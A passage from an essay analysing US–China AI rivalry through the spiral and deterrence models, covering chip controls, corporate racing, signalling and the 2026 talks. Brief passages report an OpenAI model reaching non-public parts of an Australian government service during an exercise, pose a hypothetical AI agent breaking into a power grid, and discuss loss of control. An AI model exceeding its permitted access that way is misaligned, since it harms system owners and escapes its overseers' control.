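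The existing evidence of this kind is mixed. Jervis cites Maxim Litvinov, a Soviet diplomat who privately told an American reporter in 1946 that Moscow would answer Western concessions with further demands, which supports the deterrence model for Stalin's time. But when Jervis wrote, the Soviet archives had revealed no serious plans for an unprovoked attack on Western Europe. He found little sign in the archives that Moscow would have reciprocated more generous American initiatives, but he warned that even complete records might not show how a government would have answered an offer that nobody made.

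## Whether fear or ambition drives US–China AI competition

Arguments about the motives behind American and Chinese policy on artificial intelligence (AI) depend on published plans, spending and how each government reacts to the other. Historians of the Cold War can read some of what Soviet leaders said in private, but nobody outside the American and Chinese governments can yet read their private discussions of AI policy.

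Many of these arguments concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most intellectual tasks at least as well as the most capable people, and superintelligence, which would far surpass them. Some analysts think the first country to build superintelligence could dominate all others. A greedy state would want it in order to dominate, but a security seeker might want it just as much, to keep a rival from building it first.

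### Reading the rivalry as a spiral

Xiao Qian, who studies international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks the rivalry has many features of a security dilemma. *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Xiao 2025) describes how both sides had some cause for alarm. China's rise and its industrial programmes, such as Made in China 2025, made Americans fear that their country would lose its lead. Washington then screened foreign investment more closely and restricted exports of important technologies, citing national security. In China this looked like an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American hegemony. A scholar in Beijing could hardly publish the view that China is seeking dominance, so the paper is better evidence of how Chinese experts see American policy than of what the Chinese government wants.

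Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, gives a reason why such a spiral might be hard to reverse. Western governments tend to think that rules and transparency gradually create trust, whereas Chinese diplomats more often think that trust has to come first. Beijing might therefore refuse an American offer of inspections as premature, and Washington could take the refusal as a sign that China was hiding something.

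Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe a spiral that may not have started yet. They see no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race. They worry that American talk of a race could change this. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, and Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If Chinese leaders came to believe him, they might decide they had to race even if they had no wish to dominate anyone.

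Such a race could lead to war even if neither state is greedy. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo argues that if Beijing thought American companies were close to building AGI with Taiwanese chips, it might move against the island when it otherwise would not. Beijing would expect to do worse if peace continued, which can make even a very risky war look attractive.

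The evidence that China is not racing comes mainly from what its government has published and where Chinese money goes. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, an article for The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke report that most of China's influential policy advisers are not convinced that AGI is imminent. The government mainly wants AI to help the economy move beyond low-cost exports.

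Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, reports that China's main national plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. In the five-year plan released in March 2026, China promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Its top economic planners compare AI to the steam engine and electricity. The article also reports that Beijing has made no concerted effort to bring the country's computing power under central control, which a serious state project to build AGI would need. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

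But China may be holding back only because it lacks chips. The head of DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, has said that the company's problem has been bans on advanced chips, never money, according to IT Brief UK. An AI safety consultant in Beijing told Transformer that it would make little sense for Chinese companies to bet everything on computing power when they have fewer chips and less capital.

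Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that China wants superintelligence in order to dominate. The observer also thinks China would behave as it does now with probability 0.9 if it lacked that aim, and with probability 0.7 if it had the aim but was short of chips. China's behaviour should then raise the observer's estimate that it lacks the aim only from 50 to 56 per cent. Even if China has no interest in superintelligence, it may have other ambitions. A government that sees AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, could still use it to prepare an invasion of Taiwan.

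### Reading it as a bid for dominance

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from the premise that China has "revisionist intentions" and treat AI as a means of carrying them out. They say that China is planning to invade Taiwan and has long taken the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations. They also cite a spying campaign that Anthropic, an American AI company, disclosed in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's AI to attack about thirty organisations and succeeded against about four. They regard the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed a few months before that disclosure, as an attempt to write the rules.

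People who think ambition drives China suspect that it wants an AI agreement because it plans to cheat, and because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. Either may be true, but a frightened country that was behind would also want the leader to slow down. Had China refused to discuss limits, they would have taken that as evidence of bad faith too. Spying is also weak evidence of ambition, since frightened and greedy states both do it. Taiwan is much stronger evidence, because China wants to change the status quo there. Still, China could be acting out of ambition on Taiwan and out of fear on AI.

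Dodge and Hochberg recommend denying China chips and other inputs as broadly as possible while the United States develops AI as quickly as it can. They complain that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 mentions China only twice. Xiao, by contrast, reads the plan as a call to win a race against China. Its first line describes a race for "global dominance". According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai that summer said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety limits. Glaser expected that one country's hard line would weaken the other's moderates in this way.

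Chinese commentators in turn apply the deterrence model to Washington. *What is behind the rise of 'China AI threat' narrative*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, compares restrictions on Chinese AI to the West's Cold War embargo on technology for communist countries. In this view, Americans want to stay ahead, and they talk about a Chinese threat because China is catching up.

Some Americans have argued that the United States should take the lead first and negotiate afterwards. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought the United States could use part of a comfortable lead to make AI safe, and then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime. The first part of this plan is plausible, since a country with a one-year lead can pause for six months and stay ahead.

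Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China would not go to war to prevent an American victory, and that Washington could then impose its terms without unacceptable harm. They also doubt that the Trump administration would use a lead to improve safety. The plan has a further problem if China is a security seeker, because the American effort to build a lead could itself make China race.

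Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang draw on both models in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect each superpower to deter the other by threatening to sabotage any project that might give it sole control of superintelligence. But they also warn, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that fear of falling behind might lead officials in a race to "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" of AI.

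Suppose a government values winning the AI race at 0, a rival's victory at −50, and losing control of AI at −100. If it is careful, it has an even chance of winning, so its expected value is −25. If it cuts corners on safety, its chance of winning rises to 80 per cent, provided it keeps control. It would accept up to about a 17 per cent risk of losing control in exchange for those better odds. If it valued a rival's victory at −10 instead, it would accept only about 3 per cent. A government that thinks a rival's victory would be worse will therefore take more risks with its own AI. If the rival also cuts corners, neither gains an advantage and both risk losing control.

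The threat of sabotage might discourage a government from trying to win the race to superintelligence by making victory look impossible. But each government would have to know how close the other was to superintelligence, and outsiders cannot count AI capabilities the way they count missiles. Analysts also disagree about whether cyberattacks could stop a major AI programme, and bombing another nuclear power's data centres could start a nuclear war.

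### Chip controls as a test case

American export controls on AI chips are the closest thing to an experiment, because Washington has both tightened and loosened them. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips and the equipment to make them. According to Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025), American officials said the aim was to cut off chips that served China's military modernisation and surveillance, as well as its broader economy.

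A year later Washington changed the performance limits and required licences for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains. In December 2024 it added many more Chinese companies to its blacklist. The next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons.

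In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May. On the same day, the administration warned companies that using certain chips made by the Chinese company Huawei could violate American export controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

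In April 2025 Washington had also blocked sales of the H20, a chip that the American company Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market within the earlier limits. It let sales resume in July. Chinese regulators then summoned Nvidia to ask whether the chip had hidden functions, and Nvidia denied that it did. UTS (2025), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, predicted that China would push harder for self-sufficiency.

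The clearest exchange came in the autumn of 2025. In September the United States extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. In October China announced broad controls on rare earths, which many American manufacturers need. After Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of the month, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the September extension for a year, and China suspended its new controls for the same period.

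Washington loosened its chip controls further in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for sales to China of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports that the conditions included confirmation from exporters that the chips would not go to restricted military users, and a cap on the chips' total computing power at half of what went to customers in the United States.

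In May the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters that they still needed licences to supply Chinese-owned companies outside China. On 16 November it issued a rule against remote access, in which Chinese companies use American chips in foreign data centres without importing them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives such companies more computing power than roughly 760 H200s. The rule also requires licences for most shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The bureau says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to close a way around existing controls.

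China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion": Chinese foreign ministry*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also called for consultation (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). These statements came days before a summit between Trump and Xi (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026), so they may have been partly a bargaining move.

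| | Spiral model predicts | Deterrence model predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington tightens controls | China feels less safe, retaliates and builds its own chips. | China loses capability and acts more cautiously, but its aims stay the same. | China retaliated in late 2024 and threatened to in 2026. Chip shortages have held back its AI companies. |
| Washington loosens controls | China's fear eases, and it may reciprocate. | China takes the chips and presses for more. | After H20 sales resumed in 2025, China questioned whether the chips were safe to use. |
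| Both suspend measures | Fear eases on both sides, and more agreements may follow. | The truce lasts as long as it suits China. | The 2025 truce did not prevent new American controls in 2026. |

The retaliation looks like a spiral. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which American measures become more aggressive and a cornered China looks for leverage, possibly over Taiwan. But a greedy state would also retaliate if it thought this would make Washington back down. And not all of China's restrictions were responses to chip controls. Triolo counts the rare-earth restrictions of spring 2025 as retaliation for the controls, but China announced them two days after Trump announced steep tariffs.

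China's drive for self-sufficiency does not settle whether fear or ambition drives the competition. According to Phenomenal World (2025), the chip restrictions may well have stimulated innovation in China instead of holding it back. However, China launched Made in China 2025 in 2015, and in 2017 it adopted its plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, both well before the restrictions. The restrictions may have sped up an existing policy. They could also have slowed Chinese AI in the short run while strengthening China's chip industry in the long run, so the shortages at DeepSeek are compatible with the growth of Chinese chipmaking.

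China's cool response to the H20 chip does not fit simple versions of either model. A reassured state and an opportunistic one would both have gladly bought the chips. Beijing probably saw dependence on American chips as a danger, since Washington had just cut off the supply and could do so again. Both a security seeker and a greedy state that expected a war over Taiwan would worry about this. If this is right, Washington cannot reassure Beijing much by selling it chips, because a future president could stop the sales.

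The spiral model fits the autumn 2025 exchange both as it escalated, when each side answered the other's restrictions, and as it de-escalated, when both held back. But a proponent of the deterrence model could argue that China's rare-earth controls worked. On this reading, the United States was the greedy state, and it behaved as the model predicts, pressing until it met firm resistance and then giving way.

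Chips also make motives hard to judge because outsiders can barely distinguish defensive uses from offensive ones. Dodge and Hochberg observe that the same AI model can write a legal brief and draft a fraudulent email campaign. Triolo replies that China's leading AI developers are civilian companies with few or no links to the military. They may both be right, since the army could later use what civilian companies build. Washington therefore cannot keep advanced chips from the Chinese army without also keeping them from Chinese hospitals and car makers. Even a purely defensive American policy would look to Beijing much like an attempt to keep China poor. Some American officials encouraged that impression by including the broader economy among their targets.

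A change in China's supply of chips would be a better test of its motives than the protests and threats. If China obtained plenty of advanced chips and kept using them mainly to modernise its economy, that would weaken the case for ambition. If it instead set up a large state project to reach superintelligence, that would strengthen the case. If it set up such a project soon after Washington tightened the controls, and Chinese officials privately justified it by fear of the United States, Rendall and colleagues would have been right about provocation.

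### Companies that would race anyway

Both models treat a country's arms as its government's response to other governments, but much of the spending on AI comes from companies trying to beat one another. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think there is a race to AGI, but that it is between American companies. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta would have reason to outdo one another even if China had no AI industry. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI also compete for customers at home.

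American companies have nevertheless used the race with China to argue for government funding and against restrictions. Transformer recounts a New Yorker report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an AGI Manhattan Project, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American innovation in areas like facial recognition would help Chinese competitors. In January 2025 Wang, who then ran the AI company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "Must Win the AI War". Scale AI had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022.

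Companies have also cited competition with China to argue against regulation. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning to the American government about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

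The lobbying makes this story poor evidence about China, because companies had reason to spread it whether or not it was true. The story could still be true, and Transformer accepts that some people who tell it believe it. Dodge and Hochberg would reach the same conclusions about China even if no company stood to gain.

Richardson's equation can show how much commercial rivalry might matter. Let x and y be the two countries' AI capabilities, and add a term m for the pressure that companies in the first country put on one another:

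dx/dt = ky − ax + g + m

Suppose, for illustration, that both countries have a = 1, k = 0.2, g = 0.2 and m = 3. Their capabilities then settle at 4. If the two governments resolved their quarrel, so that g fell to zero, capabilities would settle at 3.75. If they also stopped fearing each other, so that k fell to zero, capabilities would settle at 3. If instead commercial pressure disappeared, so that m fell to zero, while the fear and the quarrel remained, capabilities would settle at 0.25.

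If m is this large, neither the spiral model nor the deterrence model explains well why AI is advancing so quickly. Reassurance would not slow it much, despite what the spiral model suggests, and a believer in the deterrence model would be wrong to treat a rival's growing AI industry as a sign of hostile aims. Something similar may have happened in the Cold War, when the Soviet defence industry's need for steady work seems to have kept missile numbers rising.

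Commercial rivalry could also set off a spiral that neither government wanted. In the example, each country's fear of the other adds 0.8 to the growth of its own capabilities, even though the capabilities it fears were built by companies mostly to make money. If the rival's capabilities also cause resentment, grievance will grow too.

Company interests explain the export controls less well. Triolo thinks the controls will cost chip companies and their suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, but Washington imposed them anyway. Nvidia has called them "misguided" and argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, supports tighter controls, citing national security. With companies on both sides, commercial pressure alone cannot explain why Washington restricted chip sales, although it may help explain why Trump loosened the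 restrictions. Commerce also does not explain China's claim to Taiwan, which is far older than the AI industry.

Commercial rivalry weakens both models a good deal as explanations of AI investment, but much less as explanations of the hostility between the two governments. It also makes each government's motives harder for the other to judge. A Chinese official who sees new data centres being built in Texas cannot easily tell how much of the construction is meant to beat China and how much is meant to help OpenAI beat Google.

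## What restraint on AI could signal

A Chinese official who cannot tell what a data centre in Texas is for would also struggle to tell why its construction had stopped. Washington might have ordered the halt to reassure China, or the company might have run out of money. Signals that a greedy state would be reluctant to copy are harder to send with AI than they were with tanks.

### Telling defensive AI from offensive AI

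A country that scraps its tanks but keeps its forts gives up some of its power to attack. To do the same with AI, a government would have to drop the uses that threaten others and keep the rest, and outsiders would have to be able to check that it had done so.

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that ordinary arms control can manage this. Their paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by the research organisation RAND and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania. They place AI in an arms control "dead zone" because civilian and military AI often do the same things, and both are used across large parts of the economy and the armed forces. Inspections close enough to tell them apart would expose military and commercial secrets, while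 inspections that avoided those secrets would reveal too little. Nuclear technology is easier to inspect because it needs visible facilities with few other uses.

Vaynman and Volpe therefore want states to make military AI recognizable to inspectors. Leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" and require military AI to carry watermarks, run on distinct hardware or follow particular safety protocols. Companies might join to charge governments higher prices or to keep access to rich markets.

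Such marks would work best on hardware. If China ran its military AI only on marked chips, Americans could at least try to count them. But a greedy state could copy a civilian model onto unmarked military computers, which is much easier than disguising a tank division. Outsiders would then know only about the military AI that the state declared.

Some uses of AI are easier to classify as offensive or defensive than AI as a whole. Testing a model for dangerous abilities or keeping a person in charge of nuclear weapons adds little to a country's power to attack. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), he suggests identifying the risks of AI at each step of deploying and deciding to use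 a nuclear weapon, and agreeing on red lines. This would be easier to inspect than a division of all AI into offensive and defensive kinds, although Sun expects that neither China nor the U.S. will soon open its nuclear systems to the other.

### If the first to superintelligence could win everything

Offering restraint is dangerous if falling behind once could mean losing for good. In the earlier calculation, a government should hold back only if the chance that its rival is a security seeker is above L/(B + L), where B is the gain from successful restraint and L is the loss if the rival exploits it. Suppose B is 10, and a pause exploited by the rival brings an ordinary loss of 10, plus a further 1,000 if it lets the rival reach superintelligence first and dominate. A government that sees no chance of such dominance should pause only if it is more than 50 per cent sure that its rival is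 a security seeker. If it sees a 2 per cent chance of dominance, L rises to 30 and it has to be more than 75 per cent sure. At a 10 per cent chance, L rises to 110 and it has to be more than about 92 per cent sure.

In his paper for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon thinks people exaggerate what AGI could do to the nuclear balance. He doubts that it would enable a "splendid first strike", which would destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before it could use them, or a perfect defence against nuclear attack. Nobody could test such a complicated operation under real conditions. The defender could also use decoys, act unpredictably, disconnect important computers from networks, or find other ways to deliver its weapons. Even if AI gave a country an enormous economic and military lead, it could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

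Rendall and colleagues cite other analysts who worry that AI could find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers. Still others expect spies to wipe out any lead in AI before it matters.

Fearon's argument is a good answer to the most extreme fear, that one superpower could conquer the other. It is less reassuring about Taiwan, which has no nuclear weapons, or about trade and influence. A Chinese lead in AI might not endanger the American mainland but could still decide a war over Taiwan, if the United States stayed out or both sides kept the war limited.

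Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out that leaders who feared an imminent disarming strike could attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. Fearon's reasoning would therefore make restraint easier to offer only if officials in both governments accepted it. Mueller suggests that a leading country might also calm its rival with transparency or shared technology, so that the rival preferred the status quo to attacking. But the rival would have to trust the leading country to keep sharing after it no longer needed to.

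If states believed that leading in AI would bring a decisive advantage, fewer would pause, but a pause would be more convincing evidence that a state was a security seeker. Suppose 10 per cent of security seekers would pause, and 1 per cent of greedy states would. An observer who initially thought a state equally likely to be either type should be 91 per cent sure that it is a security seeker if it pauses. But fewer than 6 per cent of states would pause, and a refusal should lower the observer's estimate only from 50 to 48 per cent. Two governments that fear each other could therefore refuse to pause for years and learn almost nothing about each other's motives.

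The danger of losing control of AI makes a pause safer to offer but less informative about a state's motives. A ruler who wants to dominate the world has no use for a superintelligence they can't control, so a greedy state might pause for the same reason as a security seeker. If the American government stopped a training run because engineers had lost control of a model, China would be safer, but it would have learned little about American ambitions.

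### How long a signal lasts

Gorbachev's withdrawal of tank divisions stayed meaningful for some time because an army needs years to replace them. A limit on AI could become less meaningful sooner. Suppose two governments cap the computing power used to train any one model, and better methods each year halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. After three years, a developer within the cap could build a model that would have required eight times the cap at the start. A government that keeps to the limit would then be giving up much less than when it signed.

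Fast progress can also change what a state would gain by dropping its restraint. A rising greedy state has reason to behave well until it is strong, and a breakthrough in AI could make it strong within months. Suppose a signal has raised an observer's estimate that a state is a security seeker from 50 to 80 per cent. If there is a 20 per cent chance each year that events make the signal uninformative, the estimate should fall to 74 per cent after one year and 65 after three. If the yearly chance is 50 per cent, the estimate should fall to 65 per cent after one year and 54 after three.

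However, a state's aims usually change more slowly than its technology. If Chinese officials became convinced that the United States did not want to dominate China, they would not need fresh proof with every new AI model. Signals tied to a number, such as a cap on computing power, probably become outdated fastest. Inspections and regular meetings stay useful longer because each inspection provides new evidence and officials can revise the number at meetings.

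The RAND and Perry World House contributors disagree about whether slower progress would help. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which states cannot judge one another's capabilities, so a faster and more open race could be more stable. Miles Brundage, who forecasts that AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, thinks the danger is speed, because companies and countries that rush neglect safety.

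Openness would help governments reassure each other whether progress is fast or slow, since each could check the other's old promises against its new conduct. The worst case would be a fast and secretive race, and races may tend toward this because a government that fears losing will be reluctant to show its rival how far it has got. Kreps's wishes for both speed and openness would then be hard to satisfy together.

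### Whether governments can speak for companies

Private companies own most of the leading AI models, whereas the Soviet and American governments owned the missiles they bargained over. A promise of restraint from the US government means little to China if OpenAI or Google can ignore it.

Both governments have more control over the release of AI models than this suggests. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026), the technology policy scholar Mark MacCarthy describes how Washington uses export controls to decide which American models are released to the public, which are released only to approved users, and which are not released at all. Chinese companies usually let anyone download their models, but by July 2026 the government was starting to require them to keep the most capable ones closed. It also reviews AI systems before release to control what they say, and MacCarthy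 thinks it could easily adapt that review to safety.

A government could control the release of AI models without controlling their development. A company can train a model and use it for its own research without selling it, and the first superintelligence might never leave the company that built it. A government that wanted to promise a slowdown would therefore need to know what happens inside its country's AI laboratories.

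Governments also cannot recall models that people have already downloaded. MacCarthy cites an analyst's estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use through OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among models. He proposes that independent auditors test every model for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and that cloud providers and download sites refuse foreign models that fail.

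If a government restrained its companies, their complaints might strengthen the signal, because a rival could see that the limit was expensive and that officials had imposed it anyway. But the companies would also lobby to end the limit, and a new president could agree with them, as Trump did when he abandoned Biden's worldwide licensing rule for chips.

If Washington decides which models American companies may release, Beijing also has better grounds for holding it responsible for what those models do. A government that leaves its companies alone can plausibly call an intrusion by one of their models a private accident, but its promise to prevent another would not be credible.

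### Comparing the possible steps

The table compares five steps by how readily each type of state might take them. The percentages are illustrative guesses. The estimate comes from Bayes' rule and assumes the observer initially sees a 50 per cent chance that the other state is a security seeker.

| Step | Security seekers that would take it | Greedy states that would take it | Observer's new estimate | Use between states that stay hostile |
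|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 95% | 90% | 51% | Each side learns what the other means by its terms. |
| Incident alerts | 90% | 80% | 53% | An accident is less likely to look like an attack. |
| Shared safety research | 80% | 60% | 57% | Both sides' systems fail less often. |
| Relaxed chip controls | 40% | 25% | 62% | The seller earns money and keeps some leverage. |
| Inspected limits on computing power | 30% | 5% | 86% | Both sides gain time and can see a breakout coming. |

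Shared safety research has a precedent in the Cold War. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links, which are locks that keep a weapon from working unless someone enters a code, for American nuclear weapons in Europe. American officials then described the idea in public, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so sharing the idea was in America's own interest. Sharing it was also poor evidence of peaceful aims, because the locks can stop a rogue officer but not a government that has decided to attack.

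Sharing AI safety research is riskier than sharing the idea of coded locks for nuclear weapons. American officials could explain that idea without revealing how their own locks worked, and a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. But a method that makes an AI model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army. Tests for dangerous abilities look like a better thing to share first. Fearon's main worry about AGI is that it could help individuals and small groups make biological, chemical and radiological weapons, and a greedy government has as much reason as a frightened one to keep such weapons away from terrorists.

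Inspected limits on computing power would be the strongest signal in the table, because a state that wanted to dominate through AI would be giving up the means to do so. Inspectors can visit a data centre and count its chips, but their visits could expose secrets, a problem Vaynman and Volpe describe.

How much each side learned about the other's aims would depend on the terms. Suppose the United States has 100 units of computing power and China has 25. An equal cap of 50 would force the Americans to switch off half of theirs and would not yet affect China. China would learn a good deal about American aims, but the Americans would learn almost nothing about China's, because China would sign regardless of its aims. If each country halved what it had, both would give something up, but China would have to stay at a quarter of America's computing power, and a frightened China might refuse. China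 would probably have to offer something else that Washington valued, such as early access for inspectors, but Xiao's account of Chinese diplomacy suggests that Beijing would want trust to come before inspections.

When Washington relaxes chip controls, it gives up part of its lead, and it can't take back chips already delivered. But Nvidia wants the sales, so a Chinese official could attribute the decision to lobbying. China may also not want the chips. Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that the H200 was still the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese buyers had ordered few (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He thought they were trying to build their own.

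### The talks of 2026

Washington and Beijing chose mainly from the top of the table. They had already tried dialogue once, when officials met in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should always control nuclear weapons. Xiao and colleagues recount that Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to launch a new dialogue between the two governments. MacCarthy thought it might begin in July, around an AI conference in Shanghai, but the first talks took place in September.

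On 20 September Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented this as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not included. Beijing had wanted to reopen those controls more consistently than anything else, so Washington held back the concession that might have meant most to China.

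China's commerce ministry said the New York talks included the first dialogue on AI under the US-China trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments announced a standing dialogue, a channel for incidents and another exchange in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which match closely except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

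According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the dialogue would help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command. He did not promise to slow development, and China had not asked him to. In September, its foreign ministry had dismissed calls to slow the most advanced models, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

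Six days after the speech, Washington issued its rule against remote access to American chips. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. Trump told NBC that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent was more specific the next day, saying the two leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved.

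It is unclear whether the promised November round took place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had announced a date for it two days before the leaders met. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count the leaders' conversation as that round. The coverage of Shenzhen describes no separate session of the dialogue, no agreed tests and no rules for the incident channel. The month's results were Trump's undefined guardrails and the understanding on human involvement that Bessent described.

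That understanding extends the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons to other military operations, but a greedy state could accept it almost as easily as a security seeker, since a general planning an invasion also wants to decide when it starts. It might be harder to accept for a state that was losing ground and wanted to guarantee retaliation. Rendall and colleagues mention the Soviet "dead hand", a system for automating the decision to launch. Outsiders also can't see whether an officer has weighed an AI system's advice or approved it without reading it, and Bessent described no way to check.

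Dialogue and incident alerts together should raise an observer's estimate only from 50 to 54 per cent on the table's figures, even if they count as independent evidence. The chip rule may have impressed Chinese officials more. It will cost American companies sales, and Washington issued it in the week of the summit. Even if the rule's purpose was defensive, Chinese officials could not easily have known that.

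### What a cheap channel can prevent

An incident channel can be useful without revealing anyone's aims. Xiao Qian writes in the Tsinghua collection that governments may find it increasingly hard to distinguish a malfunction from a deliberate attack as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque. A government can help with that problem even if its rival assumes its aims are hostile.

Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese electricity network during a test. Chinese officials initially see a 40 per cent chance that the break-in was deliberate. They think there is an 80 per cent chance that Washington would report an accident within hours, but only a 10 per cent chance that it would report a real attack, because reporting it would alert the victim. If Washington reports the break-in within hours, they should lower their estimate of the chance that it was deliberate to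 8 per cent.

They would still have learned almost nothing about whether the United States is greedy. A greedy United States would report the accident too, because it would not want a war it had not planned or prepared for. Schelling and Halperin based arms control on common interests of this kind, and the hotline that Kennedy and Khrushchev set up in 1963 served one such interest.

The estimate depends on Washington calling early. Once Chinese engineers have found the intruder, an attacker loses little by calling to apologise, so a late call should persuade them less. It would help if Washington supplied details they could check, such as which model was responsible and which accounts it had used.

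A channel can also make silence more alarming. With the same numbers, if no call comes, Chinese officials should raise their estimate of a deliberate attack from 40 to 75 per cent. But Washington might be silent only because the company had not noticed the intrusion or had kept it quiet. EconoTimes reports that an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. If the service had been Chinese, Washington could not have warned Beijing promptly unless OpenAI had first promptly warned Washington. Both governments therefore need quick reports from their own companies before they can rely on reports from each other.

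The two countries also need to agree on what to report. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche argues that they have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves notice and no common understanding of how to respond. If American officials report only intrusions that cause damage, but Chinese officials expect to hear about all of them, honest American silence will look like concealment. The public statements also do not name anyone to answer the phone.

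Researchers have done some of the groundwork. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since October 2019 and have published three reports on what each side's terms mean. EconoTimes also quotes Kyle Chan of Brookings, who thinks official cooperation might start with sharing non-sensitive technical information but warns that distrust could hinder it.

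### Whether the talks followed a thaw

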